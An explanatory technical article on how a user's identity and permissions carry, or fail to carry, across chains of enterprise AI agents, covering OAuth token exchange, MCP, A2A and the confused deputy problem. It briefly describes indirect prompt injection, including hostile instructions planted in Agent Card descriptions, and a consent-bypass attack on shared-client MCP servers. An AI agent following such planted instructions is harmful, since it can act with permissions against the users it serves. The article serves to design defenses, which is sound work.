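# Whose permissions apply when one AI agent calls another: delegated identity and on-behalf-of authorization in enterprise agent chains

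## What happens to a user's identity when one agent calls another?

An enterprise AI agent is a program that works on a company's systems and uses a large language model to choose its next step, such as querying a database, updating a record or calling another program. Companies now connect these agents in chains, so an agent that talks to employees can hand part of a job to one that manages personnel files or customer accounts. Each call in the chain can run under the permissions of the employee who made the request, one of the agents, an account shared by many programs, or the person who built the agent. The choice determines what the request can read and change, and whose name appears in the log.

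A principal is any person, agent or service that can hold permissions. The requesting user is the person whose request started the chain. The calling agent sends a request to another agent, the called agent. A hop is one call from one agent or service to the next. The requesting user's identity and authority do not carry across hops automatically. Delegated identity means carrying both across every hop so that the last system in the chain can take them into account.

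### How agents reach tools and each other

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists managing calendars, drafting policy documents, analyzing security data and deploying software as possible uses for AI agents. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, since a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they access.

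*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the short loop that an agent runs. The paper is a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols. In each round, the agent's program sends the model the user's request, the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool, and the program calls it and adds the result to the next round's input. The loop repeats until the model's output or the program's own logic ends the task.

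The program holds the credentials and makes the calls. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, because manipulated input could lead it to disclose them. But the model's output still determines which calls the program makes, so the agent's permissions limit what misleading text can cause.

Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to find and use tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard way for one agent to delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that one program often uses both, because an A2A agent will usually call MCP servers to do its work. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, even a single MCP deployment can involve a user, a host application, one or more clients and servers, the servers that issue credentials, and the databases and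 other services behind them.

Google published A2A, the younger of the two, in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. A2A treats the called agent as opaque. The calling agent gets a published description (the Agent Card), a task number and a series of status updates. It gets no information about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, and therefore none about the credentials that agent will use for its own calls.

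### Dana, Omar and two agents

In the example used from here on, Dana is an employee who may create support tickets and read her own. Her company runs a triage agent, which may read all tickets and call a second agent, the records agent. The records agent may read and change any record, and it may assign roles, which lets it alter other people's permissions. Omar is an administrator.

Dana has less authority than the triage agent, which has less than the records agent. This difference is not careless in itself, because the triage agent must see more than one person's tickets to sort them, and the records agent must be able to change records to be useful.

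### What arrives with a request

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. After the service that stores the tickets authenticates the triage agent, it still has to determine whether the agent may open a particular ticket.

In many systems, both checks start from an access token, a short-lived and usually signed credential that a program attaches to its request. Under OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard for obtaining these tokens, an authorization server authenticates the parties, obtains the user's consent where the flow requires it, and issues the token. The server that holds the data checks the token, then answers or refuses the request.

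Suppose Dana asks the triage agent about her broken laptop, and the agent fetches her ticket with a token that she has authorized. In the form that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token would carry these fields, among others:

| Field | What it holds | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | The program that obtained the token | The triage agent |
| sub (subject) | The user or system for whom the program acts | Dana |
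| aud (audience) | The service that alone should accept the token | The ticket service |
| scope | The operations that the token permits | Read tickets |

The ticket service verifies that the token comes from an issuer it accepts and has not expired, then checks the token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), which follows a single request through the July 2026 revision of MCP, emphasizes the audience check. Most access tokens work for whoever presents them, so if services ignored the audience, a malicious tool could take a token it had received for one job and use it at any other service that accepts the same issuer's tokens.

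The service checks the scope next. It rejects a request to delete the ticket, because the token only allows reading. The scope doesn't specify which tickets can be read, so the service must use the token's subject, Dana, to apply its own rule that she can read only her own tickets. If the token didn't name Dana, its scope would be the same, but the service couldn't apply that rule.

When one agent calls another, it sends a message along with a credential. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, lists what a message in A2A version 1.0 contains: several identifiers, a role, the content, and room for extensions. No standard field identifies the user or the operation the caller wants, so the called agent has to infer the operation from free text. Documentation that the A2A project published in 2025, before version 1.0, says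 that identity belongs to the underlying web connection, where the credential travels, and not to the message.

The triage agent could write in its message that the request comes from Dana, but so could any other caller. The receiving agent can't verify the claim without a credential.

### How the user drops out at the first hop

The triage agent needs Dana's equipment record to answer her question, so it calls the records agent. It has to attach a credential to the call, and the most readily available one is its own.

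An API key is the crudest kind of credential, a fixed string that opens a service to whoever presents it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that such keys do not prove identity and tend to give broad access with no finer limits. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents for much the same reason.

With OAuth's client credentials grant, the agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and receives its own token. The token can be short-lived, narrow in scope and bound to the correct audience, and in those respects it is a large improvement on an API key. But no user takes part in the exchange, so the token doesn't identify one. The records agent receives a valid request from the triage agent, with nothing in it to identify Dana.

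The user's identity is harder to trace when the credentials belong to a service account, a non-human account with its own standing permissions that is often shared by many users' requests. If several agents also share the account, the logs identify neither the user nor the agent behind an action. According to an article on agent delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly, when three agents use the same service account, all their actions look alike in the logs.

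All of this happens while every check succeeds, because the credential is genuine and the caller is allowed to use the service. In a guide for software architects, Salesforce describes the user's identity as "lost by default" in such calls, so the service that receives the call cannot apply that user's permissions or record who started the action. Salesforce also calls this the dominant pattern for calls between agents, but it offers no figures and sells a gateway that addresses the problem. Fisher and Galluzzo, who have no product to sell, also report that long-lived keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but they don't count cases either. The design of the credentials makes clear how the user's identity is lost, but how often this happens in production is much less certain.

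Forwarding Dana's original token is the wrong fix, because the authorization server issued it for the ticket service and the records agent should reject it. If the agent accepted tokens meant for other services, it would bring back the replay problem that the audience field exists to prevent. For this reason, MCP forbids a server from passing along the token it received and requires it to obtain a separate credential for any further service it calls. OAuth has a procedure for exchanging Dana's token for a new one that still names her, but someone has to set it up at each hop.

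The agent's identity is lost instead when people share their passwords with agents, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe as a common pattern, or run agents on a laptop under their own account. The agent's requests then reach the service under Dana's name, with no sign that an agent is involved. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the log attributes the deletion to her.

Some calls don't need to carry a user's identity. Salesforce illustrates this with a fictional finance application that receives one request for a customer's portfolio and another about market trends. The portfolio depends on who is asking, while the market data is the same for everyone. The agent's own credentials are the right choice for the market data, because sending a customer's token would expose it for no benefit. But those credentials also work for the portfolio, so nothing prompts a developer to treat the two calls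 differently. The records agent in Dana's company handles requests like the one for the portfolio, since whether a change to a record is proper depends on who wants it.

### The confused deputy

The risk in that arrangement is older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true, about events he had seen some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

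Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file named STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A user once named BILL as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

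The user did not need permission to write to BILL, because the compiler had it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the user's authority to write debugging output and its own license to write statistics, but it could not specify which of the two a given operation relied on. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

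Hardy considers the easy fixes and finds each inadequate. Having the compiler refuse any output file in SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access to that directory. A list of forbidden file names would have had to include more than BILL, and someone would have had to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others needed authority over things that were not files.

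Hardy favors capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and convey the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for BILL could not pass one on. Hardy had a stake in this solution because his company, Key Logic, built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it.

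The compiler was exploitable because it had ambient authority, which is permission that a program exercises by naming an object and an operation, without indicating whose authority it is using. The records agent has ambient authority too, since it can change any record it can name. But while the compiler ran with its user's authority as well as its own, a records agent that receives only the triage agent's credentials can't use Dana's authority, even if its developers want it to.

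Agents also differ from the compiler in how someone can mislead them. The compiler took a file name in a slot meant for file names, whereas an agent's model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one body of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may never contact the agent directly hides instructions in content it reads, such as a web page or a document, and the agent then follows them. Ghumare relays a case described by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the descriptions and sample prompts inside an Agent Card carry such instructions into the prompt of the agent that reads it. A calling agent can therefore pick up hostile text while it is still looking for an agent to call.

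Booth and colleagues ask industry how to prevent these injections and how to limit the damage after one succeeds. Limiting the damage is largely a matter of permissions. In Dana's company, the first permission to consider is who may create tickets, because anyone who can create one can put text in front of an agent that reads them all.

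## Whose permissions can apply, and what does each choice cost?

When the records agent tries to change a record, the records database has to check the permissions of Dana, the triage agent, the records agent, or whoever built the records agent, or require that everyone in the chain have permission. None of these five rules gives the right answer to every request, and they fail on different requests.

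### The five rules

If the requesting user's permissions apply, the database checks whether Dana could make the change herself in the ordinary records application. The company's existing access rules keep working, and a faulty or misled agent can do no more than the person it works for. This protection is weakest for users with the most authority. If Omar asks the triage agent to summarize one ticket, the agent gets all his administrator permissions, even though it only needs to read that ticket. The software company Red Hat objects to simply passing an agent the user's token because an attacker who takes over the agent can do everything the token allows.

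Under impersonation, the database receives only Dana's identity, as when people share their passwords with agents. Delegation keeps the same limit on the request but also identifies the agent to the database, so the agent appears in the log.

The database can instead check the calling agent's permissions. The triage agent has no permission to change records, so the records agent couldn't change any while working for it. This stops an agent from exceeding its own permissions by calling a more powerful one, and it suits jobs that no user started, such as sorting tickets overnight. But it treats all users alike. Dana can reach any ticket that the triage agent can read, and Omar can't get a record changed through the triage agent. Developers can also mistake a much weaker check for this one, where the records agent verifies only that the triage agent has permission to call it, then does the work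 under its own permissions.

When the called agent uses its own credential or a service account's, the permissions attached to that credential apply. The database checks that the records agent may change records, then makes the change. One credential covers every job, and users don't need accounts in the database. The drawback is that an agent serving users 1 to n needs at least P(user 1) ∪ ... ∪ P(user n), the union of everything that any of them may do through it. Its owner can remove permissions outside the union, but removing any inside it will stop some user from doing something they are allowed to do. Van Leeuwen (2026), in *On-Behalf-Of*, objects that anyone who can mislead the agent can then use the whole union, when one person's permissions should have been the limit. Van Leeuwen works for Diagrid, which sells a service that issues delegation tokens, but the objection holds for any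 agent with such broad permissions.

The builder's permissions apply when the person who made an agent left a login stored in it. Suppose Omar built the records agent this way. The database checks Omar's permissions whoever is asking, and his name appears in the log. Omar connects the agent once, and colleagues with no database account can use it immediately. That is reasonable for data that every employee may read. For other data, the agent's access depends on Omar's job. If he is promoted, everyone who uses the agent may gain new powers, and if he leaves and the company closes his account, the agent stops working for all of them.

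The intersection rule lets a request do only what every principal in the chain may do. For a user and two agents, it reads:

P(effective) = P(user) ∩ P(agent 1) ∩ P(agent 2) ∩ S(task)

P(user) is the set of operations the requesting user may perform. Each operation includes its object, so reading one ticket and reading another are separate operations. P(agent 1) and P(agent 2) are the corresponding sets for the calling agent and the called agent. S(task) is the set of operations this job may use. In their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call the permission behind S(task) a task grant. It delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions and within the organization's policy.

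The result, P(effective), contains only the operations that belong to all four sets. When a permission has different limits in different sets, the lowest applies. If a user may approve refunds of up to $50 and an agent may approve up to $500, the agent can approve up to $50 when acting for that user.

For Omar's summary, S(task) contains only one operation, reading the ticket, so the intersection excludes the rest of his administrator permissions. Because an intersection can only remove permissions, adding another agent to the chain can never expand what the request may do.

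### Dana asks for a change to a colleague's record

Dana now asks the triage agent to change a colleague's job title, and the triage agent passes the request to the records agent. Omar, whose role as an administrator includes changing records, makes the same request by the same route. The permissions that matter here are:

P(Dana) = {create tickets, read her own tickets}

P(triage agent) = {read all tickets, call the records agent}

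P(records agent) = {read records, change records, assign roles}

| Rule | Whose permissions the database checks | Dana's request | Omar's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting user's | Dana's or Omar's | Refuses | Allows |
| Calling agent's | The triage agent's | Refuses | Refuses |
| Called agent's or service account's | The records agent's | Allows | Allows |
| Builder's | Omar's, as builder | Allows | Allows |
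| Intersection | Everyone's in the chain | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the requesting user's permissions produce the correct result in both columns. The called agent's and the builder's permissions let Dana make a change she could not make herself, which is the confused deputy problem again. The calling agent's permissions block her, but for a reason unrelated to her, since they block Omar too.

Omar's request fails under the intersection because the triage agent may not change records. Anyone else's request would fail too, because the triage agent's permissions concern tickets and the records agent's concern records, so they have none in common. Chains of specialized agents tend to have this problem because their agents are meant to do different things.

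The company could add record changes to P(triage agent). If that is an ordinary standing permission, the triage agent can then change records by itself, so a rule meant to limit authority has led the company to give the weaker agent more. The repair is safer if P(agent) is a ceiling, meaning the most that an agent may do or pass on for a user who also has the permission. The ceiling then grants no permissions to an agent that isn't acting for a user.

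### A legitimate request that the intersection blocks

Dana next makes a harmless request, asking the triage agent how many tickets are ahead of hers. To answer, the agent has to count tickets that belong to other people. P(triage agent) includes reading them but P(Dana) does not, so under the intersection the agent can read only Dana's own tickets. Dana's permissions alone would give the same result.

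Silent omission would be worse than a refusal. Some services leave out whatever a user isn't allowed to see instead of returning an error. The agent would then count no tickets ahead of Dana's and wrongly tell her that she is next.

The triage agent's own permissions would produce the right number, which is a large part of why organizations give agents more permissions than their users have. Many useful answers depend on data that the person asking isn't allowed to see. For example, a scheduling agent can find a free hour in five calendars without showing anyone the appointments. But the triage agent can still read every ticket after it finishes the count. If Dana then asks what her manager's ticket is about, only the model's output determines whether she sees the text.

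The problem predates AI agents. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) describes a file server that lets a trusted machine read files that the user may only execute. The server's owner accepts this because they believe the machine will run the files without showing them to the user. In the paper's words, the machine "offers guarantees that its clients cannot provide by themselves." An AI agent is poorly suited to that role because once its model has other people's tickets in its input, nothing guarantees that the tickets' text will stay out of its output.

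Ordinary code can provide the guarantee. The ticket service could offer a narrow operation that takes a ticket number, confirms that the ticket belongs to the requesting user, counts the open tickets ahead of it and returns only the count. If the company adds this operation to P(Dana), P(triage agent) and S(task), the request passes the intersection. The operation's code still has to read every ticket, but it does so inside the ticket service, in fixed steps that the model can't alter.

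The operation has to stay narrow. If it also accepted a search word or a colleague's name, Dana could ask how many of the tickets ahead of hers mention payroll or come from one person, and use repeated counts to piece together information she isn't allowed to read. Someone also has to foresee each question that needs such an operation, then write and review the operation.

### What earlier systems paid for checking the chain

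Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation worked out a logic for the intersection rule in the early 1990s, and later systems applied versions of it to Java programs and Android phones.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines a relation called "speaks for." Principal B speaks for principal A if a request from B counts as a request from A. A user who lets an agent speak for them gives it all their authority. For ordinary delegation, the paper uses a compound principal, "B for A," which means B acting on behalf of A. A has to issue the delegation and B has to accept it, because both contribute authority to the request. Compound principals can nest, so the records agent working for the triage agent working for Dana is a single principal that includes all three names.

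The database would look up this compound principal on its access control list, which records who may do what to an object. The list can express an intersection, or a policy that is stricter or more generous. In examples from Abadi and colleagues, a file server may refuse to send a user's own files to a workstation known to be malicious, and it may let a trusted machine read files that the user can't. They conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention." Omar's request needs only an entry for the records agent acting for the triage agent acting for an administrator, and the triage agent gets no permission of its own over records.

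This flexibility makes decisions harder to compute. Abadi and colleagues sketched a proof that a fairly general version of the access decision takes exponential time. They therefore restricted what a list may contain, so that the server can compare an entry with a request one name at a time. The entry and the request must contain the same number of names. An entry for one agent acting for Omar doesn't cover two agents acting for Omar, unless the administrator uses a special notation for repeated names.

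Running time was not a serious obstacle. Lampson and colleagues report that fetching a caller's credentials took 2.5 milliseconds and checking each new certificate took 15 milliseconds, on processors that executed two million instructions a second. The server then stored the result, typically for 30 minutes. The system was the default for the 50 researchers at their laboratory, and *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) calls it efficient enough for "a substantial user community." However, its use by 50 computer scientists is weak evidence that ordinary administrators could maintain such lists.

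Howell and Kotz later extended the logic in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* to cover restricted delegation, in which each link in a chain can pass on part of the authority. S(task) in the formula above restricts delegated authority in the same way.

Java applied a similar rule inside a single program and on a far larger scale. A running program keeps a stack, which lists the procedure calls that have not yet finished. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes how Java searched the stack from the newest call to the oldest before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, and refused if it found code without permission for the operation. A downloaded program that lacked permission to open a file could not get it opened by calling a trusted library, because the program's own call was still on the stack.

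As a deliberate exception, code with the necessary permission could mark its place on the stack, and the search would stop there and allow the operation, whoever had made the earlier calls. Wallach and Felten proved that this search gives the same results as a decision procedure based on the "speaks for" logic. They also designed an extension to calls between machines, in which the receiving machine treats everything that arrives as a statement by the sending machine. A malicious sender therefore gains nothing by inventing approvals, because it can still only make requests under its own authority.

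Java's maintainers eventually gave up the mechanism. *JEP 411* (2021), OpenJDK's proposal to retire the Security Manager component, describes a "viral growth of permissions." Every caller on the stack needed the permission, so a developer who used a library had to grant the application everything the library needed. The library's author could prevent this with the deliberate exception, but most developers didn't care to learn the rules for using it safely, and it was easier to grant all permissions to everything.

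In *JEP 486*, the follow-up proposal, Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to invoke the exception. In one of their examples, which closely resembles Dana's ticket count, an application that isn't allowed to read files requests the local time, and Java's time library has to read a time-zone file to provide it. The maintainers had to review every change to a method in either group, for the benefit of very few applications, most of which granted themselves all permissions anyway. Version 24 of Java's development kit permanently disabled the mechanism, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*.

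Some of Java's troubles don't apply to agents. The Security Manager was mainly meant to contain programs downloaded by web browsers, and Java no longer supports such programs. Slow permission checks, another of OpenJDK's complaints, hurt between procedure calls but hardly matter between agents that take seconds to respond. The burden on administrators is more relevant. If every agent in a chain needs every permission that a later agent will use, administrators will be as tempted as they were in Java to grant all permissions to everything.

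Permissions grew in the same way between separate Android apps. Felt, Wang and colleagues, in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), examined 872 apps and found that 320 (37%) both held permissions and accepted requests from other apps in the background. They then built working attacks on 5 of the phone's 16 preinstalled apps, using 15 vulnerabilities. For instance, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the right message, even if that app had no permission to change them.

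Their remedy was to have the operating system enforce the intersection rule. When app R sends a message to app D, D's permissions shrink to P(D) ∩ P(R). If D then sends a message to a third app, that app's permissions shrink in turn. The prototype blocked every attack that Felt and colleagues had found.

Under the new rule, legitimate apps would have needed permissions for things they didn't do themselves. Beer Cloud, which found bars that served a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner app to identify the bottle, so it would have needed permission to use the camera. An app that listed the songs a user had played would have needed four extra permissions to work with the music player. The phone also had to start a fresh copy of the receiving app for many messages, because otherwise a request from an app with fewer permissions would have removed permissions from the copy the user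 was working in. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve the missing permission for a single use, but they didn't build or test that.

They also exempted replies, so an app kept all its permissions after receiving an answer from an app with fewer permissions. Otherwise, Beer Cloud could not have used the phone's location after reading a barcode. The exemption is riskier for agents, because a reply becomes part of the model's input, and whoever wrote it may influence what the agent does next.

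### Red Hat's policy engine

In 2026 Red Hat built a prototype that applies the intersection rule to chains of agents. The agents hold no tokens and check no permissions. A separate policy engine looks up what the user may access and what each agent may access, computes the intersection, and allows or denies the request. Developers can therefore use agents built with any technology, as long as they use A2A, and administrators can deploy the same agent twice with different limits. The prototype uses an existing policy engine, Open Policy Agent, but any engine that can compute intersections would work.

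The demonstration has three users, four agents and five documents, and access is set by department. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin, and can open three documents directly: the finance report, the administrative policies and a summary that is open to everyone. When he works through a summarizing agent that covers Finance and Engineering, he can open only the finance report and the summary, because Finance is the only department he and the agent have in common. Another agent covers all departments, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he doesn't have access to them.

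The engine also rejects any request that isn't made on behalf of a user. An agent's permissions in this design therefore only limit what it can do for a user, which avoids the worst of what happened on Android. Beer Cloud could have used an extra camera permission at any time, whereas an agent with access to Finance can open the finance report only for a user who may open it too. Rejecting requests without a user also prevents the overnight ticket sorting that the calling agent's permissions would allow.

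Red Hat reports no trial with real users, but one of its examples shows how adding an agent can leave a chain with no permissions. The summarizing agent asks a reviewing agent, which covers Engineering and Admin, for a second opinion. When the user is Alice, who belongs to Engineering and Finance, she and both agents share Engineering. Bob shares Finance with the summarizing agent and Admin with the reviewing agent, but no permission is common to all three. He could get a summary of the finance report but could not get it reviewed.

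The demonstration has no counterpart to S(task) either. If Bob wants one figure from the finance report, the summarizing agent can still open every finance document he can. Zhou and Zhang explain that a tighter set is hard to write because an agent may learn which resource it needs only after seeing an intermediate result, so a grant fixed at the start has to leave room for unplanned steps. One system in their survey, MiniScope, selects permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes, so the grant is only as narrow as that plan.

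## How does OAuth carry a user's authority through a chain?

The records database can apply Dana's permissions only if the token it receives identifies her. Ordinary OAuth produces such a token for one program calling one service. To carry her identity further, each agent has to obtain a new token before its next call, using a standard OAuth procedure called token exchange.

### Ordinary OAuth

The usual flow, as in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), starts when a program calls a service without a token. The service rejects the call and identifies the authorization server it relies on. The program generates a secret, then opens the user's browser at that server, passing along the service's address and a value derived from the secret. The user signs in and approves. The server returns a code through the browser, and the program exchanges the code and the secret for an access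 token. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.

This works when one program needs access to one service and the user is at a browser. Dana could approve the triage agent's access to her tickets this way, but she has no browser session with the records agent and may not know it exists. If the records agent needs a database token an hour later, she may not be there to approve it.

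The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the foundation, concludes that existing OAuth works well for agents while the user is waiting and all the systems involved are in one trust domain, meaning they rely on the same authorization server. OAuth may fall short when an agent crosses domains, works for hours without the user, or serves several people at once. For example, an agent in a group chat may take instructions from people with different permissions, but an ordinary token has only one subject. South found no popular protocol for shared agents.

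Treating many programs as one client can also let an attacker bypass user consent. Some MCP servers connect many programs to an outside service under a single client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on such a server. After a user approves the shared client ID, the outside service's authorization server leaves a cookie in their browser and skips the consent screen for later requests. An attacker registers their own program with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts a new authorization. The browser sends the cookie, so no consent screen appears, and the attacker receives a code that they can exchange for access as that user. To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's consent for each program before it contacts the outside service.

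### Token exchange, step by step

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a way for a service to exchange a token it has received for one that suits its next call. Microsoft's identity service has its own on-behalf-of flow for the same purpose.

When the triage agent wants to call the records agent for Dana, it sends the authorization server a request with these main fields:

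| Field | What it holds | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| subject_token (required) | A token for the party on whose behalf the agent is asking | Dana's token |
| actor_token (optional) | A token for the party that will act | The triage agent's own token |
| audience or resource (optional) | The service that should accept the new token, by name or by address | The records agent |
| scope (optional) | The operations that the new token should permit | Change records |

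Other fields mark the request as a token exchange and give the type of each token. The authorization server validates both tokens, applies its own policy, and either refuses the request or returns a new token. Dana isn't involved, so the exchange works while she is away.

The agent normally authenticates itself to the server too. The standard lets each deployment decide whether to require this, but warns that without it, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

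When an agent lists several audiences and several scopes in one token exchange request, it requests every scope at every audience. If the triage agent needed to read tickets at one service and change records at another, it would be requesting both permissions at both services. Two separate exchanges would give it two narrower tokens.

In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute. The server usually doesn't issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, but the standard allows one for work that continues after the user has left. The old token stays valid after the exchange, and canceling it doesn't automatically cancel the new one.

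The authorization server also has to decide whether this particular agent may act for Dana. Her token can include an optional field, may_act, that identifies a party eligible to act for her. If the field identifies the triage agent and another agent submits the token, the server can refuse. A server can instead keep its own record of which agents may act for whom. Because may_act contains only an identity, it can't limit the agent to one task or one afternoon. Those limits have to come from the token's scope and expiry time, or from the server's policy.

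### Dana's request across two hops

Suppose Dana uses the company's support portal to ask for the change to her colleague's job title. The portal has obtained a token that lets it call the triage agent for her. Apart from details such as the issuer, the expiry time and the signature, it contains:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "triage-agent",
  "client_id": "support-portal",
  "scope": "tickets.read records.change",
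  "may_act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
}
```

The triage agent can't use this token at the records agent, because the audience is wrong. It submits the token to the authorization server as the subject token, adds its own as the actor token, and gets this one back for the first hop:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "records-agent",
  "scope": "records.change",
  "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" },
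  "may_act": { "sub": "records-agent" }
}
```

The subject is still Dana. The audience is now the records agent, and the scope no longer includes reading tickets, which the records agent doesn't need to do for this job. The actor claim, act, identifies the triage agent as acting for her. In this example, the server has also listed the records agent in may_act so that the records agent can make the next exchange.

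The records agent then exchanges that token for one it can use at the records database, the second hop:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "records-database",
  "scope": "records.change",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer act claim identifies the current actor, the records agent. The claim nested inside it identifies the triage agent, which acted earlier. In a longer chain, the most deeply nested claim identifies the agent that acted first.

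The database confirms that the audience is correct and the scope covers changing records. It then looks up Dana's permissions and rejects the request because she isn't allowed to change records. The scope lets the records agent attempt a change in her name, but it doesn't expand her permissions. If Omar made the same request, the subject would be Omar and the database would make the change.

Much of this depends on how the company configures its authorization server. The server can omit the act claim even when an agent submits an actor token. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token might have a narrower scope but don't require it, so a server could have left permission to read tickets in all three tokens.

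### Only the current actor counts

RFC 8693 requires a service such as the database to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only." The RFC describes the current actor as including the whole history of delegation, so the nested claims record how the request arrived.

The database may therefore base its decision on Dana, the scope and the records agent, but not on the triage agent. Omar's change failed under the intersection rule because the triage agent had no permission to change records. With the nested token, the change goes through because the database must ignore the triage agent's permissions.

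The triage agent reads text from anyone who can create a ticket, so the company might want the database to refuse role assignments for any request that has passed through that agent. The database can see the triage agent in the token, but the same rule doesn't allow it to refuse for that reason. The company therefore has to enforce its policy before the last hop. The triage agent is still the current actor when the records agent receives the call, so the records agent can refuse the request. The authorization server can also refuse to give the triage agent a token for the records agent.

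Under RFC 8693, the access decision is based only on the parties at the two ends of the chain, whereas an access control list in the "speaks for" logic of the 1990s could take every party into account. South argues that the last service must be able to verify the entire path back to the original user.

An authorization server can still enforce an intersection by narrowing the scope at each exchange. Suppose it keeps a ceiling for each agent, written C(agent). If S0 is the scope of Dana's first token, the later tokens get:

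S1 = S0 ∩ C(triage agent)

S2 = S1 ∩ C(records agent)

The database then allows only P(Dana) ∩ S2. The triage agent no longer counts, but its ceiling still has an effect because the scope is a top-level field that the database must consider. Scopes are usually broad categories, so they can express permission to change records more easily than permission to change one colleague's title. The final token also doesn't prove that the server applied the ceilings.

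The record of earlier actors does not prove that the delegation path is genuine either. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for extending or validating a path, so each service has to find its own way to detect forged or recombined paths.

### Three shortcuts

Every exchange requires configuration and another call to the authorization server, so developers have reasons to skip it. The records agent could forward Dana's original token, if the triage agent had passed it along. It could use a token in its own name, or it could obtain a token that identifies only Dana. The database would then receive:

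| Method | Subject | Current actor | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with delegation | Dana | Records agent | Records database |
| Forwarding Dana's token | Dana | None | Triage agent |
| The agent's own token | Records agent | None | Records database |
| Impersonation | Dana | None | Records database |

Forwarding works only if the database skips the audience check, which exists to stop one service from reusing a token at another.

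Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that an MCP server "MUST NOT pass through the token" it received from a client and must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. These rules are in the specification's July 2026 revision, which was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login and authorization services.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives further reasons to keep each service's tokens separate. A server may limit how often each client can call it, or inspect requests before passing them on, and a client can bypass those controls if it can use the same token directly at the next service. The server may be unable to tell its clients apart when they present tokens meant for another service. The next service's logs may also show a source other than the server that sent the request, which makes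 an incident harder to investigate. Even a server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and they are easier to add if its tokens are already separate.

The audience check works only if the authorization server knows where the client intends to use the token. MCP therefore requires clients to include the target server's address in both the authorization request and the token request, even if the authorization server ignores it. WorkOS says this has been mandatory since June 2025 and that many implementations still omit the address, but it gives no figures.

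The ban has limits. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on a user's machine and exchange data directly with the client are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. More importantly for Dana, the specification requires a separate token for the next service but doesn't require that token to identify the user. An MCP server can therefore comply by calling the database in its own name, even though that call doesn't carry Dana's identity. South wrote in 2025 that the step from an MCP server to the services behind it often relied on custom code.

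In the client credentials case, the agent uses its own token. Every check succeeds, but the token doesn't identify Dana. This is the right choice when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, as with market data that is the same for everyone.

Impersonation is harder to recognize as a shortcut, because the token has the right audience and Dana's permissions apply. RFC 8693 supports it, and an agent can get an impersonation token by submitting Dana's token without an actor token. The authorization server can limit the new token's scope or lifetime, or restrict it to a single use. However, the database can't distinguish the agent from Dana, so it can't give the agent less access than she has or block a faulty agent without blocking her.

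### The case for delegation

The OpenID Foundation's paper argues that delegation should replace impersonation. South objects that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, so nobody can later tell which of them acted. A delegation token identifies both, so the component that checks a request can treat the agent and the user differently and log who authorized an action and which agent carried it out. The paper's argument is based on what the two kinds of token contain, which it describes the same way as RFC 8693. It doesn't measure how common impersonation is.

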